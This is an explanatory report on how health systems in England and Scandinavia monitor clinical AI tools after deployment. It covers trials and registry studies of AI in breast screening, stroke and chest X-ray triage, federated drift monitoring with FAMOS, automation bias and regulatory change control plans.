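In May 2018 Jeremy Hunt, then the health secretary, told Parliament that about 450,000 women in England had not received their last invitation to breast screening. He blamed a fault in a computer algorithm that dated back to 2009, and said that between 135 and 270 women might have had their lives shortened. That range came from a statistical model, and no one had traced individual deaths. Within weeks the government lowered its estimates to 174,000 women affected and fewer than 75 lives shortened.

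The cause was less clear than Hunt had suggested. An independent review reported in December 2018 that the organisations in charge had never properly agreed when screening invitations should stop. Some official documents implied that women should receive invitations until their 71st birthday, but many local services had long stopped at 70. By that account, much of the software was doing what its operators expected, and the failure was largely in the specification.

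The problem came to light when an upgrade to the invitation system gave local services more information about the ages of the women they were inviting. This information showed that some women in a trial of screening at older ages were not receiving their final routine invitation. Public Health England, the agency then responsible for the programme, alerted ministers early in 2018. The women themselves were unlikely to report the problem, because few people would notice a missing invitation.

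Matching two national lists could have found the gap years earlier. Women are invited every three years until they turn 71, so each should receive an invitation between her 68th and 71st birthdays. The NHS lists everyone registered with a GP, with their dates of birth, and the screening programme lists its invitations. Each year, an analyst could join the lists by NHS number and count the women who had turned 71 without an invitation in the previous three years. The 174,000 missed invitations, if spread evenly over nine years, come to about 19,000 a year, when the count should have been close to zero. This check would not have required risk adjustment, control limits or waiting for cancers to appear.

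But the analyst would first have needed to know the rule. An analyst who believed that invitations stopped at 70 would have written the check on that basis and found little wrong. Similarly, a hospital monitoring an AI tool cannot tell whether the tool has got worse until someone has written down which patients the tool should assess and how many errors are acceptable.

Counting omissions in this way would also help detect faults in AI software. Some hospitals use software to move urgent scans up the queue. If the link between scanner and software breaks for one type of scan, urgent scans of that type are not moved up. Comparing the scans taken with the scans the software processed would reveal this the next morning. England's national imaging data could not support such a check because it has no field for AI.

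### Note-writing tools outside the device rules

All the manufacturers' duties described above apply only if the product is a medical device. On 29 July 2026 the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) set out when note-writing tools qualify. According to HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026), products do not qualify if they are intended only to transcribe, summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. Some other note-writing products do qualify. Because the status depends on what the manufacturer intends the product for, one tool can be a medical device while another built on the same language model is not.

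This reversed what many in the NHS had understood. Under NHS England's earlier guidance, a tool that only transcribed was probably not a medical device, but one that used generative AI to summarise probably was. The Royal College of Physicians, which objected to the change, said suppliers had needed to register their products as class I devices to join the NHS's list of note-writing suppliers. A year earlier, the MHRA itself had advised GPs to use only registered devices. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to the heads of NHS organisations on the day of the announcement, describes the NHS's use of these tools as increasing.

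The MHRA's position has some logic. A doctor who reads and signs a draft is responsible for it, as with a letter typed by a secretary, which needs no medical device regulation. The argument is stronger for transcripts than for summaries, because a doctor can spot a wrong word on the page fairly easily but has to remember what the patient said to spot an omission. The Annie case also shows that errors get through even when the rules require a review. However, Annie was a class I device, and that status did not protect the patient either.

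The loss of surveillance is smaller than it may sound, because a class I manufacturer had to produce a summary report only every three years and did not have to estimate how many people used its product. The more important losses are the duties to report serious incidents within 15 days and to look for trends. If a supplier now learns that a new version of its tool drops the word "no" from test results, the device rules do not oblige it to tell the MHRA or other customers, although its contracts with hospitals might. Hospital staff can still record an incident in the NHS's own system, which receives about 9,000 reports a day. HSSIB expects to report in the summer of 2027 on how these tools have harmed patients or might do so.

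The exemption for tools that suggest clinical codes could also affect the monitoring of other AI. If an update makes a tool record more illnesses, patients' predicted risks rise, which can mask excess deaths. Analysts could allow for this if they knew the date of the update and which practices had installed it, but the device rules do not require the supplier to record either.

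## Studies that follow patients' outcomes after AI is introduced

Most cancers that an AI tool misses never lead to an incident report, but a cancer registry should record them whether or not anyone suspects the software. Researchers in Scandinavia and England have used registries, a national audit and hospital records to see what happened to patients after AI was introduced. Such records can be used to check whether AI helps patients on average, whether it harms those in one group or at one hospital, and whether it has become worse since a study ended. Nearly all the researchers set out to measure the average effect. An average benefit across 100,000 women can hide harm at one clinic, and a version that the supplier releases a year later may not have the same benefit.

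Breast screening offers the best data. A screening programme has records of whom it invited, how each reader judged each mammogram and, through the cancer registry, which women later developed cancer.

### Detection rates and interval cancers

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the other, an AI program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The program also marked suspicious areas for them. According to Lund University, the radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading.

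Those figures alone could not show that the new procedure was safe, because readers can find more slow-growing tumours while missing dangerous ones. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which meant waiting two more years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and is the source of the rates and percentages below. The numbers of cancers are calculated from these.

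| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women it cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the procedure narrowly passed. With so few interval cancers, the top of the confidence interval would be about 35% above any observed ratio, so a ratio above about 0.89 would have failed. Even if both groups had developed the same number of interval cancers, the researchers could not have ruled out a rise of a third. MASAI is good evidence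 against a large increase in missed cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces them.

With AI, the radiologists found about 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have been diagnosed within two years if screening had missed them. Some would have been found at the next screening, and finding them sooner may have spared the women harsher treatment. Others may never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need.

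Sensitivity can mislead in the same way. If AI had led radiologists to the 76 extra cancers without any fall in interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%, because every extra cancer found counts as a success. Overdiagnosis can't improve the interval cancer rate in this way. The interval cancers in the AI group also looked somewhat less dangerous. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers, against 89 in the other group, and 38 interval cancers that had reached stage T2 or beyond (usually more than 2 cm across), against 48. Gommers and colleagues did not test whether chance could explain these differences.

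A high AI score on the earlier mammogram doesn't always mean the program found the tumour. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier images of 46 women with interval cancers and judged that readers had missed 8 of the cancers. An AI program gave 27 of the 46 examinations an intermediate or high score, but marked the wrong place in 11 of them. Analysts who saw only the scores would count those 11 as cancers the program could have caught.

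### When the comparison groups differ

Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, began using the AI program Transpara in routine screening in November 2021, based on simulations with old mammograms. One radiologist read the mammograms with low scores, and two read the rest with the program's help. Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (2024), compared 60,751 women screened in the 13 months before the change with 58,246 screened in the 11 months after it. The share of women recalled for further tests fell from 3.09% to 2.46%, the share found to have cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, and radiologists did a third less reading.

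The women in the later group had waited longer since their previous screening, a median of 993 days against 845, so their tumours had had more time to grow. The median wait and the detection rate both rose by 18%, but the longer wait is unlikely to explain the whole increase in detection. In *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* (2026), Ilse Vejborg, who heads the region's screening programme, compares women with similar waits. Detection rose from 0.64% to 0.96% among women screened between 2.33 and 2.66 years after their last visit. It also rose among women with shorter and longer waits, though chance could explain those increases.

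A second difference, which is harder to dismiss, is that about half of the rise in detection came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct, which in many women would never spread. In *AI Detects More Breast Cancers*, a news release from the radiologists' society RSNA, Andreas Lauritzen said researchers still needed to make sure overdiagnosis did not increase.

The Danish researchers took their outcomes from biopsy and surgery records, and followed some of the women for only 180 days. That is long enough to count the cancers that screening found, but not the ones it missed. The missing data matters most for the low-score mammograms, which one radiologist now read instead of two. By the end of 2022, single radiologists had read 53,438 low-score mammograms, recalled 215 women and found 14 cancers. All 14 were new or had changed since the previous mammogram,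 which was available to the radiologist but not to the program. A radiologist who sees one cancer in about 3,800 mammograms could easily overlook it, and only later diagnoses would show how often that happened.

All the women in the study had passed the two-year mark by October 2024. In a February 2026 talk to Danish doctors, more than four years after the region began using AI, Vejborg still listed interval cancer data as the next step. Denmark's records would allow a better comparison than the original one. RKKP's *Dansk Kvalitetsdatabase for Mammografiscreening Årsrapport 2024* (2024), the yearly report of the national screening register, shows that only one of the five regions met the target of screening women every two years. Analysts could therefore compare the change in the Capital Region's interval cancers with the change in regions that had similar delays but had not yet adopted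 AI.

In England, researchers have used a national audit to compare hospitals and patients with and without AI. Hospitals must report every stroke admission to the Sentinel Stroke National Audit Programme. *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2025) used its records on 452,952 patients at 107 hospitals from 2019 to 2023 to study Brainomix 360 Stroke, software that helps doctors spot blocked arteries on brain scans. Patients with a large blockage may need a thrombectomy, in which a specialist threads a tube into the artery and pulls out the clot.

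The researchers arranged for 26 hospitals to introduce the software. The share of stroke patients there who had a thrombectomy then rose from 2.3% to 4.6%, compared with a rise from 1.6% to 2.6% at the other 81 hospitals. After allowing for the national trend, the odds of thrombectomy rose by a further 24% at the 26 hospitals (95% confidence interval 8% to 43%). These hospitals were not chosen at random and may have been improving in other ways. But 56 of the 81 comparison hospitals had also begun to use stroke AI by the end of the study, which would make the software look less useful than it was.

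The researchers also made a less convincing comparison between individual patients within the 26 hospitals. Once the hospitals had the software, 5.9% of patients whose doctors used it had a thrombectomy, compared with 3.4% of the others. After adjusting for age, stroke severity and other factors, the odds of thrombectomy were 57% higher with AI. A different adjustment, which weights patients to make the two groups more alike, reduced this to 29%. At some hospitals, doctors may have had to send each scan to the software by hand. A doctor who already suspected a large blockage would have been more likely to do so, and also more likely to refer the patient for treatment. The audit did not record why doctors did not use the software, so no adjustment can fully remove this bias.

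The thrombectomy rate is also a measure of treatment, and more treatment isn't always better. Of the patients whose doctors used AI, 47.1% left hospital able to look after themselves, compared with 45.6% of other patients (the paper's count for the second group does not match this percentage). In both groups, 10.5% died in hospital. The audit asks about disability again at six months, when the result would be more meaningful, but only 22.6% of patients had an answer recorded.

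If the software and the doctor both missed a blocked artery, the patient would appear among the 95% who had no thrombectomy. Needless transfers are equally hard to detect. Patients at smaller hospitals left for a specialist centre after a median of 128 minutes with AI and 192 without it, but those figures cover only people transferred for a thrombectomy. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* has the same limitation. It covers 970 patients at Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg, all of whom had a thrombectomy, so it includes nobody whose blockage went unnoticed. The time from first scan to the start of the procedure fell from 47 minutes to 35 after the hospital introduced the same software.

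### A faster report without a faster diagnosis

Random assignment removes most of these problems, and the LungIMPACT trial showed that hospitals can do it cheaply in routine care. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by GPs at five English hospital trusts. The AI program qXR read every X-ray. On half the days, chosen at random, it also moved X-rays that looked abnormal to the front of the queue for a radiologist. The researchers took the dates of later scans and diagnoses from the hospitals' ordinary records and checked them by hand.

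Using AI to move X-rays up the queue did not get patients scanned or diagnosed noticeably sooner. Radiologists' reports were ready after a median of 34 hours instead of 47, but patients waited 53 days for a CT scan with or without prioritisation. That figure includes many scans done for unrelated reasons, but among patients scanned within two weeks, the median wait was also the same in both groups, at 8 days. Lung cancer took 44 days to diagnose with prioritisation and 46 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Faster reports achieve little when the hospital has no free CT scanner. In a smaller, earlier study by the same researchers, staff reported X-rays at once and sent patients straight for a scan, which cut the time to diagnosis by almost half.

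This result is firm but narrow. Because the program read the X-rays in both groups, the trial can't show whether radiologists who use AI miss more or fewer cancers than those who work without it. The researchers did gather some other evidence on misses. The program and the radiologist disagreed about something on 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and judged that 4,994 needed some action. The paper's summary gives 6,750, which appears to include the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.

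Of the 558 people diagnosed with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the program flagged and the radiologist reported as normal. Their diagnosis took a median of 106 days, compared with 38 when both had found something abnormal. Some of those flags may have concerned a different problem, such as an enlarged heart, so a radiologist who trusted the program more might not have caught all 53 cancers. Another 33 people had a normal result from both and waited a median of 177 days for a diagnosis. Follow-up stopped on 5 June 2025, only 156 days after the last X-rays, so the trial must have left out some cancers that both the program and the radiologist missed. The national cancer registration data would by now include many of them.

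### Harm at one hospital or in one group

Gommers and colleagues found that AI improved sensitivity in women of all ages and with all types of breast density. This is reassuring about large groups, but a minority that made up 5% of the women would have had about four interval cancers in the AI group, too few for any analysis to show whether the program worked badly for them. In LungIMPACT, Woznitza and colleagues found no significant effect at any of the five trusts, but University College London Hospital had only about 40 of the cancers, so a delay of several weeks there could also have gone unnoticed.

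Norwegian researchers studied a much larger sample by running AI on mammograms whose outcomes were already known. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran Vara, a competitor of Transpara, on images from just over a million examinations at ten breast centres between 2004 and 2021. They matched its scores to 5,977 cancers found at screening and 1,812 interval cancers. No radiologist had seen Vara's output when the women were screened.

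There were enough cancers to show differences between sites. The program's AUC ranged across centres from 0.896 to 0.937 (1.0 would be perfect). It was 0.927 on images from Siemens machines and 0.895 on those from GE machines, with confidence intervals that don't overlap. The cause of these differences is less certain. For example, only one centre used Philips machines, so the program's AUC of 0.900 there could reflect the machines, the staff or the local women. Even so, a health system could do this analysis before buying a tool, then monitor the sites where it performed worse more closely.

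Old mammograms can't show how radiologists would have responded to the program. If it had cleared the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores without human review, that screening would have missed 107 of the cancers that radiologists found. Two radiologists had independently rated 12 of those as at least moderately suspicious. The program also gave scores in the top 3% to 344 women with interval cancers, and an alert might have led to earlier diagnosis. But in 226 of these cases both radiologists had judged the mammogram negative, and they might have dismissed the alert as well.

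England's EDITH trial is meant to test AI in live screening on a scale large enough to measure interval cancers. The government announced it in February 2025 in *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, and BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that five AI products would be in use at 30 sites from April 2025. The start was delayed by at least a year. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's entry in a public register, lists the first enrolment as 1 May 2026 and the last as November 2028. The entry describes the trial as recruiting, but its last edit was in November 2025, so it does not confirm that the first women joined on time.

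The plan is to include 660,000 women unless they opt out. Each clinic day will be randomly assigned to one of three procedures: two people read the mammograms, as now; AI replaces the second reader; or AI decides whether one person or two should read them. Each group should have about 220,000 women, enough by the earlier sample-size formula to detect a 20% rise in interval cancers. The main analysis, however, will count only recalls and cancers found at screening. The analysis of interval cancers has to wait until women have had a second screening or more than three years of follow-up, which for the last women to join means late 2031.

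Even EDITH will have limited power to judge a single product. Each centre will use one AI tool, assigned at random. If five tools share the centres equally, each tool will have about 44,000 women in each group, and the smallest rise the trial could reliably detect would be from 3.0 to about 4.1 interval cancers per 1,000 women. A single centre would have about 7,300 women and roughly 22 interval cancers in each group. To address part of this problem, the researchers will run the participating suppliers' tools on stored mammograms towards the end of the trial and compare their accuracy by make of scanner, age, ethnicity and breast density. Because every tool will read the same images, differences between the women will not affect the comparison.

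### Software that changes after the study

A trial's result applies to the software version that was tested, and suppliers usually update their software before a trial ends. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the MASAI trial used Transpara 1.7.0. The Copenhagen programme had switched to version 2.1.0-B by the time MASAI's interval cancer results appeared in January 2026.

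The best evidence on whether that matters comes from the Norwegian comparison of versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same mammograms. Larsen and colleagues report that the newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score hardly changed. So the update probably didn't reduce accuracy, but most of its gain was on cancers that radiologists already found. A health system that judged the new version only by its agreement with radiologists would have overestimated the improvement.

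Users also change the AI's settings. In May 2022, about halfway through the Danish study's period with AI, the Capital Region raised the score below which a mammogram needed only one reader. Vejborg reports that the recall rate was 2.72% before this change and 2.29% after it. The study's overall rate of 2.46% is therefore an average across two procedures, and only the second stayed in use.

The English researchers handled software updates differently. Brainomix upgraded its stroke software from version 10 to version 11 during the evaluation, as it did for its other customers, and Nagaratnam and colleagues analysed the results from both versions together. In LungIMPACT, the supplier kept qXR at version 4.0 for the whole trial, which makes the results easier to interpret but less representative of routine use. Neither approach could have revealed a gradual decline in the software's performance.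 The LungIMPACT researchers checked each quarter separately, but they compared days with and without prioritisation, and any loss of accuracy in reading X-rays would have affected both.

A successful tool tends to spread until no hospitals are left to serve as a comparison group. NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) says that every stroke centre in England had AI by the summer of 2024. If thrombectomy rates fell next year, analysts could not use hospitals without AI to work out whether the software or something else was the cause. They could compare hospitals that use different products or that installed an update on different dates, but only if someone had recorded the products and dates.

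A Norwegian trial design could be adapted to keep a comparison group. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health (FHI) runs the national screening programme and the cancer registry. Its paper *AIMS Norway* describes a randomised trial that will include about 140,000 women. Two radiologists will read each mammogram in the control group, while one or two will read each mammogram in the other group, depending on Transpara's score. The program also scores the control group's mammograms, but those scores stay hidden until data collection ends. Researchers will then be able to measure the program's accuracy among women whose care it did not influence. This avoids the distortion that occurs when a correct alert changes the outcome. If Norway continued the hidden scoring for a small random group after the trial, it could measure each new version's accuracy in the same way.

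FHI's *Referat Faggruppe i radiologi Mammografiprogrammet* (2026), the minutes of an April meeting of the mammography programme's radiologists, records that more than 80% of women were agreeing to take part in the current trial and that recruitment should finish in 2026. A second trial of about 40,000 women was waiting for IT suppliers. The radiologists supported dropping two further trials and instead offering a different AI program, from the company Lunit, at the six remaining centres in the south-east. Two radiologists would still read every mammogram independently, with AI as an aid, and the organisers hoped to proceed without asking each woman for consent.

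That study would be quicker than a trial and could continue for years, which suits surveillance. But it would have the same weakness as the Danish comparison, because the women screened before and after the change may differ. Keeping both human readers limits the risk to patients while the study runs.

None of these designs gives a fast warning, because interval cancers take years to appear. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried out monitoring that does not wait for outcomes. One of the EDITH trial's five registered objectives is to work out how to monitor AI across the country if the screening programme adopts it.

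### Which registers record the use of AI

At least one national register already records whether AI was used for each patient. In July 2021, England's stroke audit added a field for hospitals to state whether AI software helped to interpret the patient's brain scan. This let Nagaratnam and colleagues see that doctors had used the software for only 15,377 of 28,670 patients (54%) at hospitals that all had it. If they had known only when each hospital switched it on, they would have diluted any effect by counting the other 13,293 patients as exposed, as analysts of English chest X-rays can't avoid doing.

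The researchers describe the stroke field as a simple yes or no. They mention no field for the software version and don't report separate results for versions 10 and 11. Without the version, the audit can help show whether patients do better with stroke AI in general, but a faulty update would be hard to trace. Hospitals outside the evaluation also used rival products. A hospital changes its software far less often than it admits patients, so it could report the product and the date of each update once, and the audit could then match them to patients by admission date.

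Norway's cancer registry holds more detail on fewer people. For women who agreed to join the AIMS trials, it stores the Transpara AI score for their mammogram, the radiologists' assessments and any later cancer. This is a nearly complete exposure record, but it depends on a research project and on consent, so about one in five women is missing. In early 2026 the screening programme had only a draft plan for using AI in routine reading.

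The registry may soon also show which radiologist read each mammogram. According to the same group's minutes for February, FHI's *Referat Faggruppe i radiologi Mammografiprogrammet* (2026), the regulations now allow the registry to record an identity number for staff who carry out examinations or make diagnoses. Staff can refuse to have their number kept permanently. If many refuse, analysts will find it harder to tell a decline in the software's performance from a decline in how carefully radiologists read.

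Denmark's screening register covers every woman invited, but none of the national indicators Vejborg lists is about AI. They cover participation, recall, cancers found and interval cancers, all reported by screening round. The Capital Region introduced AI midway through the seventh round, which ran from 2020 to 2023, so the figures for that round combine women screened with and without it. Ugeskriftet's *Dansk Kvalitetsdatabase for Mammografiscreening* says that the register will now report every year instead of once a round, which should reveal problems sooner. The region's own systems do hold the missing information on AI, because radiologists see the score from Transpara, the AI program, next to the images.

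In Sweden, the Gothenburg researchers used register data to follow their stroke patients, but they sorted them by date into periods before, during and after the introduction of the software. Sorting by date works reasonably well at one hospital that switches once. In a country where hospitals adopt different products at different times and update them on their own schedules, hospitals have to report the dates and someone has to collect them. FHI's *Kvalitetsstatus i Mammografiprogrammet* shows that collecting data from hospitals can be difficult even in a well-run programme. BreastScreen Norway meets 71 of its 92 quality indicators and misses the others mainly because it has no system for collecting the data, some of which hospitals hold but don't pass on.

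## Trials of live monitoring in hospitals

A hospital can check on an AI tool on the day of a scan, without waiting years for interval cancers to appear. It can check whether the images going into the tool look different from usual, whether the tool is reporting more or fewer abnormalities, and whether staff agree with it more or less often. These checks don't require ground truth, the correct answer for each patient. But all three measures can change for harmless reasons or stay flat while the tool fails.

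The checks don't require images to leave the hospital. In federated monitoring, software analyses the data inside each hospital and sends only summary results to a central point. A national team could then compare the same tool across many hospitals.

### A simulation at two NHS trusts

Luis and colleagues installed a federated monitoring system called FAMOS at two large NHS trusts, where it monitored two commercial AI tools that look for abnormalities on chest X-rays. The team used X-rays from the hospitals' archives, all taken before September 2024, instead of new patients' scans. They ran 898 X-rays from the first site and 564 from the second through the tools as if the images were just arriving. They chose the images to fill quotas by age, sex, season and other features, so the mix differed from that of an ordinary week.

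Both tools ran on computers inside the hospitals, and results reached the dashboard an average of 20 seconds after an image entered the system. This shows that the software can run in a hospital and draw the charts, which is a narrower finding than the paper's conclusion that real-time monitoring of deployed AI is feasible. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes FAMOS.

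Nobody introduced a fault to test FAMOS, and neither supplier updated its tool during the study. The results therefore can't show whether FAMOS would detect a failing tool, or how quickly.

The results for images and AI findings also come from the first site only. FAMOS kept its raw data for 30 days, and the team extracted the second site's data too late. Luis and colleagues recommend keeping the data for longer. In live use, a 30-day limit would be a serious weakness, because a missed lung cancer may go unnoticed for months.

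### Flagging unusual images

FAMOS passes each X-ray through RAD-DINO, a Microsoft model that turns an image into a long list of numbers describing its appearance. Similar images get similar numbers. Comparing X-rays pixel by pixel doesn't work well, because a small shift in the patient's position changes nearly every pixel. Many of RAD-DINO's numbers rise and fall together, so the team used principal component analysis to combine them into 27 uncorrelated scores, which preserved 88% of the variation between images.

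A statistic called Hotelling's T² then measures how far each image lies from the average. If z is the list of an image's scores, m is the list of average scores and S is the matrix that describes how the scores vary together, then

T² = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)

Because the scores are uncorrelated and standardised, T² is roughly the sum of their squares. A score one standard deviation from the average adds 1, and a score three standard deviations away adds 9. With 27 scores, the average T² is about 27. The team set the threshold at 53.3, and 78 of the 898 images exceeded it.

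Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the flagged images had real quality problems. They attribute the problems to poor positioning in 43 images, implants or medical devices in 16 and artefacts in 12, with some images in more than one group. These counts are out of 66 images, and the paper does not explain what happened to the other 12.

The total of 78 is a poor measure of image quality, because the method flags about the same share of images whatever their quality. The team drew 1,000 random resamples of the same X-rays, found the T² value that 90% of the images in each resample fell below, and set the threshold near the top of those 1,000 values. A threshold chosen this way will flag slightly under 10% of the images used to calculate it (8.7% here), even if every X-ray is excellent.

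To monitor a tool, a hospital would need to set the threshold during a period when the tool was known to work, then count how many later images exceeded it. Suppose a hospital takes 200 chest X-rays a day and 18 normally exceed the threshold. That count would typically vary by about four by chance. If a new scanner raised the count to 40, staff would see the change the next day.

It would be more useful to know whether T² would detect a subtler change. Researchers could test this by running FAMOS on stored images from before and after a scanner upgrade like the one De Vries and colleagues described.

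### Charting what the AI reports

The team monitored the tools' findings with the risk-adjusted CUSUM, a running score that Steiner and colleagues developed to track deaths after heart surgery. Here it tracked how often the AI reported an abnormality. The team used a baseline set of images to estimate how likely each tool was to report each finding in a patient of a given age and sex, then watched for a doubling or halving of the odds. They simulated a stable tool 5,000 times for each finding and set the alarm limits so that about 5% of the simulations gave a false alarm.

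Most findings stayed within their limits. The first tool reported more haziness in the upper lungs than expected and fewer cases of two changes in the aorta, the body's main artery. The second tool reported more masses in the mediastinum, the space between the lungs.

Chance could easily explain all four signals. If the two tools could report 40 findings between them, the team would have run 80 tests, and with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, they should expect four. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for the number of tests. Age and sex are also weak predictors of what an X-ray will show. In a bad flu season, a perfectly accurate tool would report more hazy lungs, and the chart would signal.

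### Do readers become less critical?

The third part of the study looked for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Four readers at each site reviewed 180 X-rays with the AI's findings, in ten sessions of 18 over three months. They could accept the AI's output for an X-ray only if they agreed with every finding, and otherwise had to reject it. A tool that lists more findings per X-ray would therefore tend to get more rejections.

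At the second site, the log-odds of acceptance rose by 0.074 per session (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.137, P = .020). By this estimate, acceptance rose from about 70% in the first session to just over 80% in the last, or about two more of the 18 X-rays. At the first site there was no clear trend (a change of −0.010 per session, P = .72).

The readers at the first site were mostly experienced radiographers who did the reviews in dedicated sessions. Those at the second were senior trainee radiologists who fitted the reviews around clinical work and on-call shifts. Tired or busy readers may well accept more of an AI's suggestions, but comparing two sites can't separate the effects of workload, experience and chance.

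The rise at the second site is also weaker evidence than its P value suggests. When the team charted each reader separately, one became more likely to agree with the AI, one became less likely and two showed no lasting trend, and none crossed the control limits. The statistical model let readers start at different levels but assumed that they all shared one trend. When readers move in opposite directions, that assumption can make the average trend look more certain than it is.

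Even a real rise could mean either that readers had stopped checking carefully or that they had learned when to trust the tool. The paper's abstract describes the trend as "suggesting evolving automation bias", but Luis and colleagues acknowledge in the results that they can't tell these explanations apart without ground truth. One way to tell would be to include some X-rays that the AI is known to get wrong. Readers who accepted more of these errors over time would be checking less carefully.

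### A tool can be stable and wrong

All three measures can miss a serious decline. Suppose a tool reads 1,000 chest X-rays a month, 20 of which show cancer. It flags 100 X-rays, including 16 of the 20 that show cancer. After a faulty update, it flags only 10 of those 20, but the images look the same as before and it still flags 100 in total.

Agreement with radiologists would barely change either. Even if the radiologists read every X-ray correctly, they would disagree with the tool on 100 X-rays instead of 88, a difference that chance could easily produce. Yet the tool would miss 10 cancers instead of 4. If the radiologists sometimes followed the tool's advice, they would disagree with it even less often.

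A tool can also perform badly from its first day. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) cites a program for diagnosing Covid-19 whose AUC was above 0.95 on public datasets but about 0.70 once hospitals used it. Its AUC stayed between 0.66 and 0.74 over 19 weeks of use, so a monitor that took its baseline from the first few weeks would probably have missed the problem.

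*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) describes a proposal by Venugopal and colleagues to run two similar AI models alongside the one in use and look for cases where it disagrees with them. This could reveal the faulty update in the example above, as long as the other models didn't have the same fault. But the hospital would have to run two extra models for each one it monitors.

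A cheaper method is to rerun stored X-rays with known diagnoses through the AI after every update. With 200 stored cancers, the fault in the example would cut the number flagged from about 160 to 100, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

### Who acts on an alert

In March 2025 the MHRA used FAMOS to explore what should happen after an alert. The exercise was part of the pilot of the agency's AI Airlock, a programme in which regulators and developers use real products to test how well the rules work. Clinicians, lawyers, regulators and AI specialists discussed the dashboard at a workshop but did not respond to alerts about live patients.

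The participants' main conclusion was that an alert cannot show whether an error has occurred, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*. Someone has to investigate, often using data that isn't in the dashboard. The participants also noted that FAMOS could miss a fault that affected only one group of patients, because it did not include demographic data, which hospitals often record incompletely.

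Participants suggested two thresholds, a lower one that triggers closer monitoring and a higher one that triggers action. This is sensible because a hospital can monitor a tool more closely without disrupting care. The higher threshold would have to leave enough time to prevent harm. Some participants warned against reacting to every small change, because frequent model updates may make drift worse.

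One suggestion was to investigate any deviation of 5% from normal. If this means 5% of the usual rate, the threshold would be too sensitive for many hospitals. If a tool normally flags 600 of 6,000 X-rays a month, the count would differ from 600 by more than 30 in about one month in five through chance alone. A large hospital group could use a 5% threshold more easily than a small hospital.

It was less clear who should receive the alerts. Participants thought a hospital's own managers might deal with a change in how often staff agree with a tool, while the law requires manufacturers to report certain wrong diagnostic results. Some feared that reporting every wrong result would overwhelm the system. Manufacturers and hospitals each complained that the other did not engage enough. This matters because a hospital can see the patients but usually needs the supplier to fix the software.

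### Updates agreed in advance

When the supplier fixes the software, a significant change may require a new regulatory assessment. A predetermined change control plan is meant to avoid the delay this would cause. Before the product goes on sale, the manufacturer agrees with a regulator or approved body which updates it may make later, what evidence each update needs and when to reverse it. Chow and colleagues note that the FDA has issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in the United States.

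Britain had no formal legal provision for these plans when the second phase of the AI Airlock tested them, from late 2025 to spring 2026. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), draft regulations published during the reporting period included the plans, but only for products that an approved body oversees. The regulations would not allow them for class I devices such as Annie, the record-summarising tool.

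Monitoring can trigger an agreed update and show whether it worked. Suppose a mammography tool normally recalls 5% of women, and its update plan lets the supplier change the threshold if the rate stays above 8% for a week. A scanner upgrade pushes the rate to 12%. Staff confirm that the upgrade is the cause, and the supplier proposes a new threshold and tests it on images from the upgraded scanner, including cancers confirmed by biopsy. If the tool still finds enough of the cancers, the hospital installs the new threshold, records the date and watches whether the recall rate returns to normal. If it doesn't, or if other problems appear, the hospital restores the old settings.

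The test on known cancers is essential because a supplier can bring any tool's recall rate back to 5% by moving the threshold, even if the tool can no longer tell cancers from healthy breasts. The chart that triggered the update would then look normal again.

A single service that screens 2,000 women a month finds about 18 cancers in that time, too few for that test to measure precisely how many the tool now misses. A national programme could collect enough cancers sooner by pooling images from every service with the same scanner software. It could also delay the software upgrade at other services until the tool had passed the test.

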